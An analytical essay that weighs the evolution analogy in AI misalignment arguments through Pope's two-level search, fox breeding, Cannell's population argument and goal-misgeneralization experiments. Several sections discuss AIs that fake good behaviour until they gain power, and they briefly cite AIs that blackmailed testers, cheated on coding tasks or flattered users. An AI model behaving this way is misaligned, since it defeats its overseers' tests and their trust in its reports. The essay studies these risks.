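Real natural selection doesn't meet most of the proof's conditions. DNA consists of discrete letters, mutations are more likely in some directions than others, and an organism's fitness depends on what other organisms are like. For example, having sons increases fitness most when males are scarce, so the slope of the fitness landscape changes as the population evolves. The proof can be adapted to large populations that mix their genes thoroughly, but not to a species that splits in two.

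Nostalgebraist, the blogger who also criticised Cotra's forecast, objected to the word "equivalence" because the step size and noise pattern differ from those of ordinary gradient descent. This seems a minor problem, because engineers use many variants of gradient descent with different step sizes, and people on both sides of the misalignment argument usually treat them alike.

A more serious problem is that *x* stands for different things in the two cases. In a neural network, *x* is the list of weights, which largely determine how the trained system thinks. In evolution, *x* is the genome, and a step up the fitness gradient produces a slightly different newborn that still has years of learning ahead of it. So even if the mathematics is entirely correct, we may learn little from it about how training shapes an AI's goals.

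### Evolution as a two-level search

Pope builds his objection on this difference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He describes evolution as a two-level search, meaning a search over learning systems, each of which then does its own learning. In most animals, one round goes like this:

1. A new generation begins life with slightly varied genes.
2. Each animal learns from experience for as long as it lives.
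3. The animals die, and what they learned is lost.
4. The genes of the animals that reproduced most become slightly more common.

Pope assumes that a brain updates at least twice a second as it learns from experience. That comes to about 1.2 billion updates over 20 years of within-lifetime learning. Natural selection updates the genes once in the same time.

Culture changed the third step for humans, because people pass on some of what they learn. If 1 part in 10,000 of each generation's learning becomes a lasting part of the culture, 1.2 billion updates shrink to 120,000, and culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. The fraction is an assumption, but even if it were a thousand times smaller, culture would still advance over a hundred times faster. The calculation also treats one brain update as equal to one generation of genetic change, though Pope thinks the brain's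 update is probably better.

Other animals also pass on some learning, as long-tailed tits do with their calls, but humans build up far more knowledge from one generation to the next.

### The sharp left turn

The "sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's name for a possible event in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas and the methods that had kept it aligned stop working. Human history is the usual precedent. After millions of years of slow change, people went from stone tools to spacecraft with almost no change to their brains, and their behaviour diverged from what would maximise their genetic fitness. People who expect AI to repeat this pattern think gradient descent will produce an inner learner that improves much faster than gradient descent can improve it.

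Pope explains the jump in human abilities without assuming that brains suddenly improved. Our ancestors' brains improved smoothly, but this made little difference for a long time because each generation had to start learning almost from nothing. Once people could pass on enough knowledge, the billions of learning updates that had been going to waste began to add up, and the jump was large because so many had been wasted before.

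AI developers waste very little in this way. They get the best results by using most of their computing for one large training run, not by dividing it among millions of small networks and deleting each one. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing to tune the design of GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, as it used for the final training run. The company predicted some of the model's abilities from versions trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing. Researchers have also tried methods that have an inner and an outer training loop. One of these, Model Agnostic Meta Learning, used 10 to 40 times as much computing in the inner loop as in the outer one, but later work got about the same performance with almost no computing in the inner loop.

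Developers lose little by starting each new model from scratch, although the practice resembles the waste in evolution, because each leading model has used far more computing than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, reusing the computing from all the earlier models would add only about 11% to the latest one. The gain humans got from culture was closer to a factor of 100,000.

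### Why modern people behave differently

The two-level search also gives Pope an explanation for the gap between human goals and genetic fitness. Pope argues that modern and ancient people are the results of separate training runs on different data, so it's no surprise that they behave differently. Their genes are nearly the same, but each person's brain learned from scratch in its own surroundings. People often describe the gap as a failure of training, in which evolution trained humans on the savannah and humans then ended up in a world of ice cream and contraception. Pope thinks this description is wrong because a person living today never trained on the savannah.

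For example, genes supply a reward for sweetness and fat, but a child comes to want ice cream by eating some and enjoying it. To reproduce this, an AI developer would have to train one network, then train another of the same design from scratch on different data, and expect the two to match.

Pope concludes that neither the sudden rise in human abilities nor humans' divergence from fitness is evidence about AI. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, so other carmakers have nothing to learn from its safety record. He argues that developers would repeat evolution's result for the same reasons only if they built an inner learner whose objective left out human values, let it do around a billion times as much optimization as the outer search, and never supervised it.

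Pope explains the gap in values less completely than the jump in abilities. Separate training runs explain why modern people behave differently from ancient ones, but not why ancient people lacked a desire to spread their genes. Pope had addressed that in a 2022 essay, arguing that no ancestral human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so none could value it, and that selection can only favour a trait that some individuals have and others lack. Neither this argument nor Hubinger and colleagues' point about DNA explains why people lack an overriding desire for grandchildren.

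### A child growing up as the better comparison

In the same essay, Pope proposed comparing AI training with how a person acquires values while growing up. Within-lifetime learning adjusts a brain's connections directly, as gradient descent adjusts weights, and both the brain and a large network have far more adjustable parts than a genome. Billions of people with different genes and upbringings provide examples of this learning, whereas the human species evolved only once. Researchers can also study learning and experiment on it today, but they cannot go back to observe which traits selection favoured in early humans.

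In weighing the evidence about how goals relate to training, Pope gave roughly 60% of the weight to human learning, 4% to evolution and 36% to everything else, including economics and experiments on AI. He later said he had moved a lot of weight towards the experiments.

In human learning, the nearest thing to a training objective is the brain's own reward signal, and people often refuse to maximize it. Pope imagines a button that would stimulate your brain's reward circuitry as much as possible but kill someone you love. Most people wouldn't press it, because they have come to care about the person. He finds this reassuring, because someone who grew up loving dogs would be very unlikely to wipe them out if they became enormously powerful.

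The misalignment argument therefore still partly holds when AI training is compared to human learning instead of evolution. If AIs learn values as people do, they may still not pursue their training objective. But they would tend to value whatever they were dealing with when training rewarded them, and developers can influence what that is. An AI that came to value honesty because its honest answers were rewarded could be what its developers wanted, even if it didn't care about its score.

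But people all have roughly the same reward circuitry. Pope accepts that a snake with human-level intelligence, raised in human society, would probably learn very different values because it would lack that circuitry. An AI lacks it too, and has whatever rewards its developers provide. Evolution also had a vast number of generations to adjust human rewards, and a bad set of rewards killed only the animals that had it. Developers of a very powerful AI might not get as many attempts.

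### Mowshowitz on learning from precedents

Pope's 2023 essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, responded that Pope asks for far too close a match between evolution and AI training. Almost any two events differ in their causes, so hardly any argument from precedent would survive if a difference in mechanism were enough to defeat it. Mowshowitz also argued that an inner learner only has to be better than the search that produced it at whatever matters. It doesn't need a billion times as much optimization, and it makes no difference whether anyone created it deliberately. Pope replied that he had listed only what it would take to repeat the human case by the same mechanism, and that AIs could become misaligned in other ways.

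Mowshowitz also imagines a history in which civilization took millions of years to develop, with steady gains throughout, and people devoted themselves to spreading their genes. He argues that it would be strange if that history didn't make us expect smoother progress and better-behaved AI. Our actual history must therefore be some evidence for less smooth progress and worse-behaved AI.

Pope's answer depends on how likely each theory made the jump in human abilities. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that inner learners have a general tendency to leap ahead of the search that built them, and thinks this tendency would make a human jump certain. If a jump had only a 1% chance of happening without the tendency, seeing one should raise their belief in the tendency to about 96%. But if culture made a jump 95% likely anyway, their belief should rise only to about 21%. Pope thinks the second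 case is close to the truth, and that the steady history Mowshowitz describes is almost impossible.

On this point, Pope has the better argument about abilities if his account of culture is right. Mowshowitz is correct that a different history would have been evidence, but if that history was unlikely under every theory, its absence is very weak evidence. However, Pope worked out his account after the event, and Mowshowitz points out that most people wouldn't find the mechanism obvious without knowing the result. This is a reason to put the chance of a jump below 95%.

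Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about other routes to sudden progress. Pope thinks AI abilities could still take off quickly if AIs do AI research or gather their own training data. He expects a smaller jump than culture gave humans, and he thinks developers can test both processes on current systems first. Mowshowitz replies that AIs improving AI research is much like humans working out how to teach other humans, which Pope holds responsible for the human jump. He adds that large numbers of AIs doing research at computer speed might accelerate progress by orders of magnitude without any wasteful two-level search.

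It's unclear whether alignment methods would keep up if that happened. Pope considered eight alignment techniques alongside eleven recent advances in AI capabilities, such as better ways of dividing computing between a network's size and its training data. He expected some interference between them, but nothing catastrophic for any pair. Mowshowitz objects that these examples all come from systems of similar ability, and he fears the methods will fail in much more capable ones. Neither of them relies on evolution here, so it doesn't help settle the disagreement.

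### Byrnes on designing a learner

Steven Byrnes agrees that within-lifetime learning is the better comparison, but he draws a much less comforting lesson from it. He imagines an intelligent designer called Ev, who wants to create humans with high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives, such as aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests her humans on the savannah, adjusts the design, and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

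When Ev comes back, some people are avoiding ladders and worrying about the position of Jupiter. Others explore imaginary worlds in video games without leaving the house. People who dislike the appetite she gave them take Ozempic to change it. Although Ev chose every drive for a sensible reason, she would have struggled to predict any of this. Byrnes expects AI developers to be in the same position if they let AIs invent new technology and act on their own for long periods.

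Pope objects to comparing programmers to evolution because programmers choose learning methods for different reasons from the ones that shaped the brain. This is a good reply to people who treat human evolution as a statistical precedent for engineering. It is weaker against Byrnes, whose story would work just as well if humans had a designer. His conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that nobody corrects the learners while they change their world, so developers who kept testing and retraining their AIs would be in a better position than Ev in Byrnes's story.

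Byrnes also pointed out that the language models of 2023 couldn't learn on their own as people do, or as AlphaZero did when it mastered chess by playing against itself. He thought future AIs probably would, and that what they learned might change their values. Pope replied that a system can only teach itself if it can tell its good attempts from its bad ones. This is easy in chess, where each game has a clear result, and in mathematics, where a program can check a proof, but much harder for scientific theories or military strategies.

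That limit may be weakening. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that models trained on tasks with checkable answers were already getting substantially better at tasks without such answers. He was still less sure about work such as writing a novel or planning a Mars mission than about programming.

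### Buckman's opposite pairing

Jacob Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* offers an alternative to the comparison with a child growing up. It compares gradient descent to evolution, and human learning to in-context learning, in which a language model learns from its prompt. If a prompt contains a few examples of a new task, a model can often do the task straight away, with no change to its weights.

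Buckman thinks this explains why AI training looks so unlike human learning. Training takes several orders of magnitude more text than any person sees, and teaching a network one new skill can ruin another. In-context learning is much more like the way people learn, since a person can learn from an explanation or a handful of examples and rarely loses a skill suddenly. Human intelligence also develops in two phases, slow genetic evolution and quick learning within a lifetime, which match training a model and using it. He also cites the mathematical link between selection and gradient descent, and describes calculating gradients as a far more efficient way to get the same update.

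He admits the match isn't perfect. Large language models already have more parameters than human DNA can account for, and a model at the start of a conversation contains far more knowledge than a newborn has. Training seems to put much of what a person has to learn after birth into the weights.

If Buckman is right, AI has something like the two-level search that Pope thought developers avoided. Gradient descent produces a learner, which learns things during a conversation and loses them when the conversation ends. An AI that kept good notes and passed them to later copies would have a kind of culture. A jump like the human one wouldn't necessarily follow, but Pope's explanation of the human case would no longer be a reason to rule it out.

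Training on long chains of reasoning raises a similar possibility. Developers now reward models for solving hard problems over many steps, and one can think of each attempt as a short lifetime of learning. This still differs from evolution in two ways. Gradient descent can make individual reasoning steps more or less likely, whereas an animal's experiences don't change the genes it passes on. The model also starts each problem with everything in its weights, including what it knows about human values, whereas each animal has to learn from infancy.

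### Karpathy and Amodei on pretraining

Two AI researchers have discussed where pretraining fits in the evolution analogy. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), another of Patel's interviews, Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, said he was reluctant to compare AIs with animals because "we're not doing training by evolution". He argued that evolution must have built a great deal into a zebra, since it can run after its mother within minutes of birth. Language models start by imitating what people have put on the internet, and he calls them ghosts rather than animals.

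Yet Karpathy also calls pretraining "crappy evolution", because it is the practical way to give a system enough built-in knowledge and ability to learn from rewards afterwards. Patel objected that evolution provides an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that during pretraining the model memorises facts and also develops circuits for learning and solving problems. He would like to strip out much of the memorised knowledge and keep the circuits, which would make pretraining more like evolution.

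Patel also offered a figure that seems to support Buckman's pairing. He estimated that one of Meta's Llama 3 models stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for every token (a word or part of a word) of training data. While processing a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token in temporary memory, about 35 million times as much. That gap resembles Pope's ratio of a billion brain updates to each change in the genes. But most of the 320 kilobytes can't be new information. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a token can carry at most about 17 bits, and on that basis the gap is only a few hundredfold. Patel wasn't sure that the comparison was relevant.

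In his interview with Patel, Amodei placed both pretraining and reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) between human evolution and human learning. He placed in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. A human brain begins life with regions already connected to particular senses and muscles, whereas a model begins with random weights and needs to train on trillions of words. Its training therefore has to provide some of what evolution gave people, as well as what people learn.

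Both were trying to explain why models need so much data, not discussing misalignment. A process can resemble evolution in how much data it needs without resembling it in how it shapes goals. But their views count against simply choosing one comparison over the other. If pretraining does some of what evolution does and some of what childhood learning does, Pope's 4% for evolution may be too low, though there is still a real difference between adjusting weights directly and selecting on genes.

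### What the objection does to timelines

Pope accepts that a search can find human-level intelligence. He considers this obvious, but counts it among the few things evolution does tell us about AI. His account even supports the timeline argument in one respect. If nearly everything animals learned was lost when they died, much of the computation in evolution's search did nothing to improve the result, and engineers who avoid that waste should need far less computation.

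The choice of comparison matters even more for the estimate. If AI training resembles a childhood, the relevant figure is the computation one brain performs while growing up, which is the basis of Cotra's lifetime anchor. That is 17 orders of magnitude below her evolution anchor. If Pope persuades someone who had relied on the evolution anchor, that person should expect advanced AI sooner and be less confident that it will have strange goals.

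The change in timelines is smaller than a difference of 17 orders of magnitude suggests, because AIs don't start with a newborn's brain. Cotra recognised this when she raised her lifetime anchor. Pope regards the brain as proof that much more data-efficient designs exist, which is encouraging for anyone trying to build one. But knowing that such designs exist doesn't show how to build one or how long it will take, just as knowing that the brain runs on 20 watts doesn't show how to build an equally energy-efficient computer.

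Pope's reassurance about AI goals comes from his view of how people acquire values. Byrnes makes the same comparison as Pope but doesn't share that view. Someone who agrees with Byrnes could accept that evolution is the wrong model for AI training, expect advanced AI sooner as a result, and remain just as worried about its goals.

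## Selective breeding and human population growth as counterexamples

Pope thinks natural selection works too differently from AI training to be much evidence about AI goals. Other critics accept that the two are similar but deny that this is a reason to expect badly misaligned AI. Some compare AI developers to animal breeders, who choose the traits they want and can correct their mistakes. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argues that natural selection did produce what it selected for, since there are now about eight billion people.

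### Breeding for friendliness

Paul Christiano compares AI training to selective breeding in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He considers natural selection a weak analogy for AI training, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. If people bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), he thinks they would quite likely get friendly, corrigible humans, at least across the range of behaviour we see today. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until the humans it produced had abilities far beyond ours.

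Christiano thinks breeding could eventually fail. In the same essay, he agrees with Yudkowsky that AIs have a good chance of taking control from humanity, and that a capable AI with almost any goal might perform well in training to keep its influence. The comparison with breeding changes when he expects the failure. The timing matters because, if AIs stay friendly until they are well beyond human ability, they can help people make the next ones safe.

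Christiano also disputes Yudkowsky's expectation that alignment will fail when an AI's abilities jump. He sees no foreseeable way of building AI that requires such a jump, because developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more intelligent.

Later versions of the argument use dog breeding as their example. People chose both the traits they bred for and the surroundings the dogs lived in, much as developers choose a model's training text, tasks and rewards. It therefore makes more sense to judge dogs by how they behave around people than by how single-mindedly they spread their genes, and by that standard breeding has worked fairly well. The dog comparison also captures developers' control over what gets rewarded, which Pope's comparison with childhood leaves out. A child's brain sometimes makes bullying or lying feel good, and parents can't rewire it.

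Even so, a dog's affection might not be enough to make a very powerful mind safe for people. For example, a superintelligent dog might want to replace people with owners who played with it more.

### The Siberian foxes

The best-known breeding experiment began in the Soviet Union in the 1950s, when the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to learn whether breeding animals only for tameness would also give them other features of domestic animals, such as floppy ears. According to Science News' *Fox experiment is replaying domestication in fast-forward*, the researchers started with a pilot in which they tested about 100 silver foxes a year and bred the calmest dozen or so. In 1960 Belyaev's colleague Lyudmila Trut began a larger programme with a dozen calm foxes from the pilot and the calmest 10% at another farm.

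A standard formula in genetics shows why this can work quickly:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the population's average, *h*² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, and *R* is how far the next generation's average moves. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 10% average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If offspring inherit a third of the variation, each generation bred from the tamest 10% is about 0.58 standard deviations tamer than the last. After six generations, the average fox is tamer than all but about 1 in 4,000 of the original population. The breeders wouldn't need new mutations, because breeding combines gene variants that different foxes already carried. The formula overestimates the change over long periods because the useful variation gradually runs out.

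In the sixth generation, 2% of the real foxes ran up to people and lay down beside them. The researchers called these tamest animals "elites". Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* reports that their share later rose to about 70%. The researchers also bred a separate line for aggression. *Fear and Foxes* reports that after more than 50 generations the two lines differ clearly in behaviour and genes.

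*Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025) describes a study that compared ordinary Finnish farm foxes with foxes from a line selected for tameness for more than 30 generations. The groups were small, with 9 or 10 ordinary foxes and 12 to 19 tame ones. The tame foxes were more willing to take food from a person's hand and had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood, both before and after being caught and held. Crosses between the two groups had intermediate results, as one would expect if much of the difference is genetic.

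Belyaev's fox experiment is good evidence that deliberate selection can produce a friendly temperament. But the breeders had a head start because their foxes came from captive stock. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces them to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s and some were already unusually friendly. The founding group of 30 males and 100 females probably carried most of the variation the breeders needed. When Belyaev tried to start with wild river otters, few of them bred in captivity and the experiment ended.

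A language model trained on human writing may be more like the farm foxes than the otters, because it can already imitate friendly people. It can also imitate hostile people, so further training could make it friendly or hostile, just as breeders produced both tame and aggressive foxes from the same starting stock.

The foxes also changed in ways nobody had selected for. Lord and colleagues list curled tails in 9% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, and white patches in 12% and 1%. Belyaev thought such traits were side effects of tameness. Lord and colleagues doubt this, because some of the traits had already appeared in foxes in Canada and chance can cause large differences between small populations. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* points out that the aggressive line had domestic traits too, and argues that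 life in cages had favoured animals able to breed there, which would be a form of selection the farms' owners did not intend.

Developers could make the same mistake with traits that are harder to see than white fur. A tiger's orange coat is conspicuous to us but not to the deer it hunts, which can't easily tell orange from green. Selection hid tigers only from their prey, and training may similarly remove an AI's flaws only where the tests can detect them. The simplest pattern that passes every test may still be the wrong one, although neural networks' tendency to learn simple patterns rules out many strange possibilities.

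### MacAskill's list and Gillen's reply

In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that the evolution analogy helps to explain AI training to a layperson but is a bad guide to how difficult alignment is. His most basic objection is that evolution wasn't trying to produce creatures that would maximise their fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers will try to produce AIs that behave well in them. He also lists several things that developers can do and evolution could not. The fox breeders couldn't do most of them either.

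| What AI developers can do, according to MacAskill | How far fox breeders could do it |
|---|---|
| Watch the AI in a wide range of situations, including ones chosen to make it fail | Slightly, with simple tests of how foxes reacted to people |
| Shape an individual mind in detail throughout training | No, they could only choose which foxes bred |
| Look inside the mind with interpretability tools, which partly reveal what a network is computing | Hardly at all, though later researchers measured hormones and gene activity |
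| Train against a general desire to replicate or gain power | Only by selecting against visible traits such as aggression |

The AI researcher Jeremy Gillen replied that MacAskill had misread the role of the analogy. In Gillen's reading, the book's point about the complicated link between training and goals applies to a single training run. By this he means gradient descent on fixed training data, with nobody examining the result and making adjustments. MacAskill's list is about the whole development process, in which people do both, so it bears on the book's other premises, about how hard it is to detect and fix problems.

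The lesson from evolution could be entirely right about single training runs but still be a poor guide to the AIs that people end up using, because developers can discard AIs that fail their tests. Suppose 90% of training runs produce an AI with the wrong goals, and the tests catch 95% of these bad AIs and pass all the good ones. Out of 100 runs, about 4.5 bad AIs and 10 good ones will pass, so only 31% of the AIs that developers keep are bad. If the tests catch 99% of the bad AIs, the figure falls to 8%.

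Critics of Gillen's reply said that the book doesn't draw this distinction clearly, and that an argument about single runs needs a further step before it applies to what companies do. Gillen's reading makes the book's reasoning more consistent, but it also limits what the evolution analogy can support. On that reading, human history shows that alignment isn't automatic, which MacAskill accepts. It can't show how often developers would miss a problem or fail to fix it, because nobody was checking early humans for problems.

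### Tests on an animal without power

Rob Bensinger of MIRI grants that engineers have many tools evolution lacked, but doubts that these will be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but the general eventually becomes able to seize power, and tests done before then may not reveal what he would do afterward. Even if the ruler could read the general's mind and stop him from thinking about coups, that change would have to last once a coup could succeed.

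The same problem limits what we can learn from the foxes. A fox that lets someone pet it has shown only how it behaves in a cage, where it has no chance of taking control of the farm. Developers can test an AI with a fake opportunity to take over, but a very capable AI might notice that it is fake, and a real opportunity would be too dangerous to offer.

Breeding does provide some evidence about smaller amounts of power. Large dogs left alone with a toddler could easily kill the child, but very few do. However, neither dogs nor foxes know that their behaviour determines whether they will breed, so they have no reason to fake good behaviour. An AI might understand what its tests are for. Suppose that in the earlier example one bad AI in five behaves well in every test the developers can devise. Out of 100 runs, 18 bad AIs and 10 good ones will pass, so at least 64% of the AIs the developers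 keep will be bad, however many tests they add.

Christiano thinks developers can study this kind of deception before it becomes dangerous. MacAskill hopes that people can align AIs slightly weaker than humans, then work with those AIs to align somewhat stronger ones, and so on. This resembles Christiano's breeding programme, in which the friendliest and smartest of each generation look after the next. Bensinger expects such helpers to be either too weak to solve the problem or capable enough to have their own reasons not to solve it.

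In his answer to Bensinger, MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all this work would be insufficient. He has put the risk of an AI takeover at 1% to 10%, and he favours many partial safeguards, including ways to slow AI development. The argument about the general is a good reason not to treat passing tests as proof of safety. But it doesn't establish what share of AIs would behave well until they had power and then change, and breeding experiments can't either. The disagreement over whether the risk of takeover is a few per cent or close to certain depends largely on that share.

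### Cannell's case that evolution succeeded

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Cannell judges evolution by its results, measured roughly by how many copies of human genes exist. He scores humans above 10,000 on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1. Soares objects that people don't consciously pursue fitness, but Cannell sees this as a criticism of one detail of an enormously successful design.

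Cannell thinks several motives together produced this result. People want sex and love their children, and some also deliberately seek many descendants, as nobles concerned with their bloodlines did. If the other motives began to fail, genes that encourage the desire for many descendants would become more common. By analogy, developers could get what they want from AIs that don't have the training objective as their goal, and some badly aligned AIs wouldn't matter much.

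Cannell also argues that if becoming intelligent usually made species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilizations, perhaps built by dinosaurs or relatives of elephants. He is right that observers could have found such ruins, so this evidence avoids the observation selection effect. But it is weak, because no other species is known to have reached our level of intelligence, and the lack of ruins may only mean that none got far enough to fail in this way.

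Cannell's optimism depends on power being spread among many AIs. If each cares at least a little about humanity and their selfish aims conflict, he expects the selfish aims to cancel out. With 100 equally powerful AIs whose selfish aims are independent, the average of those aims would be about a tenth as strong as in a single AI. But a company may run thousands of copies of one model, and averaging would not remove the flaws they share. Cannell accepts that if the first very powerful AI suddenly took over the world, his comparison would no longer hold and the danger would be much greater.

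### What counts as success

Critics of Cannell objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not larger populations as such. Suppose carriers of some gene always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene harms the whole group, and once everybody carries it all families are 20% smaller than they would otherwise be. A population that was stable, with one surviving offspring per parent, ends up with 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 per parent and shrinks by 12% each generation. The gene still spreads, because at every stage its carriers leave more offspring than non-carriers.

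Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and species, which limits genes like this one, and that humans are a success on any reasonable measure. But relative frequency can't measure the success of a whole species, because the shares of competing genes always add up to 100%. It applies to individuals, and many people knowingly pass up chances to make their own genes more common. The critics also warned against seeing an impressive outcome and then deciding that it was the goal of the search, which would make any search look successful.

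Even when counting people instead of gene shares, the answer depends on the date, since birth rates have fallen sharply. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* gives this decline little weight because it is recent and most people still want children. Some of Cannell's readers added that groups with more children will eventually replace those with fewer.

That could happen fairly quickly. Suppose 1% of people belong to families that double in number every generation, while everyone else declines by 20%, and children always follow their parents' habits. The growing group would make up half the population after five generations, or roughly 140 years. Before then, the total population would have fallen by more than 40%. In reality many children abandon their parents' habits, so the recovery could take much longer. Natural selection can correct the decline only because people keep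 reproducing and dying. Developers might not have 140 years to correct a powerful AI, and the AI could try to stop them.

Another way to judge the result is by what people would do with much more power over their own biology. They might move their minds into computers and leave no DNA behind, which would be a complete failure by Cannell's measure even if everyone were delighted. Soares is concerned with this kind of future, and argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that the future wouldn't be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only the way humans value genetic fitness, as one thing to trade off against others.

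| Measure of success | Result for humans | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people so far | Very successful | AIs with other goals can still produce what developers want for a long time |
| Birth rates now | Close to replacement worldwide and falling | Good results can fade when conditions change, unless something corrects the AIs |
| What people would choose with far more power | Unknown, but probably not as many copies of their genes as possible | An AI that gained control might give human welfare a low priority |

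Human population growth so far does little to settle the argument between Cannell and Yudkowsky, because both theories predict it equally well. Yudkowsky's theory is that proxies work until new technology separates them from fitness, so he too would expect humans to multiply for thousands of years. Cannell is right, though, that critics can't simply count a future extinction caused by AI as a failure of evolution, since whether AI will cause extinction is what's in dispute.

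A human population of eight billion shows that a mismatch in goals can coexist with a good result, but not that humans share the objective natural selection applied to them. Cannell's argument therefore leaves most of the misalignment argument intact but weakens the further inference from misaligned AI to disaster. That inference is strongest if AIs gain enough power to pursue their own goals without human help, which is also the situation that population figures give us the least evidence about.

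### The effect on timelines

Accepting both objections gives no reason to expect AI later, because neither changes how much luck or computation evolution needed. The breeding comparison even gives some reason to expect AI sooner, because a breeder can select for intelligence directly, as Shulman and Bostrom noted. The foxes show how fast directed selection can be, but their speed doesn't carry over to the whole of evolution, because the breeders mostly rearranged variation that already existed. Rearranging the genes in a worm population would never produce a human brain, so a breeder starting from worms would have to wait for many useful mutations. Gradient descent avoids that wait by calculating which changes to make.

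Breeding for friendliness as well as intelligence would slow the gains in intelligence. Suppose a breeder keeps the best 10% of each generation. If the breeder selects on intelligence alone, the parents will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. If the breeder first keeps the friendliest third and then the most intelligent 30% of those, which is still 10% overall, the parents will average only about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, provided the two traits are unrelated. Intelligence would then rise about a third more slowly. This would still be far faster than natural selection, but the breeder could fall behind someone who selected for intelligence alone.

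## What experiments on trained AI systems show without the analogy

Foxes, dogs and human birth rates are indirect evidence about AI. Some critics of the misalignment argument think nobody should still rely on such evidence, because researchers can now train AIs and observe what they do.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the evolution analogy to a base rate for war casualties. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, which is a sensible starting point for a guess about the next war. But it would be absurd to estimate casualties in the Ukraine war this way, because even poor reports from that war are more informative than an average over all wars. Similarly, the essay argues that a broad comparison with evolution may have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI in 2005. Researchers have since collected direct evidence about how trained AIs behave in unfamiliar situations,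 and the essay argues that even weak evidence of that kind is much better than the analogy.

Its author had once relied on a similar comparison with animals. Intelligent animals all seem to pursue goals, so in 2015 it seemed very likely that any AI that behaved intelligently would have obvious goals too. Language models then learned to hold intelligent conversations with little sign of goals. The comparison misled people about those models, although developers have since trained models to pursue tasks over many steps.

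According to one reader of the essay, the underlying argument is that a low error in training doesn't reveal how a system achieves it, so nobody can confidently predict what the system will do elsewhere without studying it further. The argument doesn't mention evolution, and on this view human evolution is only one example of the problem. Experiments on AIs could then replace it as the main example, and their results would strengthen or weaken the argument.

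### What everyday use can show

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) applies a similar standard to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Millions of people use AIs every day, often with new tools and in many situations absent from the training data. They rarely if ever catch an AI plotting to kill everyone, though Barnett and colleagues think the book's theory would most naturally predict that they would. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly goals, because developers trained the AIs to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

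Yudkowsky and Soares list specific evidence, including AIs that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users excessively. Barnett and colleagues point out that people do all of these things, and they think the behaviors fit human drives, learned from human writing, better than the alien drives Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

S.K., who answered the essay line by line on the forum LessWrong, disagrees, arguing that some AI behaviour doesn't look human. GPT-4o, for example, developed a fixation on spirals and encouraged its users to post about it. Human drives wouldn't be very reassuring either, since ordinary people have taken part in genocide. S.K. also argues that everyday use can't show what an AI would do with real power. No model could yet take over or survive without people, so a model that wanted to get rid of them would have gained nothing by trying.

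That last reply applies the story of human evolution to AI. Humans seemed to pursue genetic fitness until they had contraception, and today's AIs have not yet faced the most important change, which is having enough power to manage without humans.

Even so, Barnett and colleagues are right that good behaviour is some evidence of good goals. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that training gives AIs dangerously wrong goals, and a one-in-three chance that such goals would have become obvious by now. If they haven't, that person should lower the 60% to 50%. Only someone who is sure that the wrong goals would stay hidden until AIs had power should stay at 60%. Barnett and colleagues object to this kind of theory, which nothing seen in everyday use could count against.

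Experimenters don't have to wait for circumstances to change, because they can change them on purpose.

### Proxies in trained systems

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an AI to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the AI learned to run to the right. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the AI often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system's skills carry over to a new situation but it uses them for the wrong goal.

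*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case of the right behaviour for the wrong reason. Another is a program that was meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken them.

Both cases resemble the human one. Running right is a proxy for reaching the coin, roughly as a taste for sweetness is a proxy for nutrition. Developers have a standard remedy: they include training examples in which following the proxy doesn't achieve the objective. In CoinRun, for example, they could vary the coin's position.

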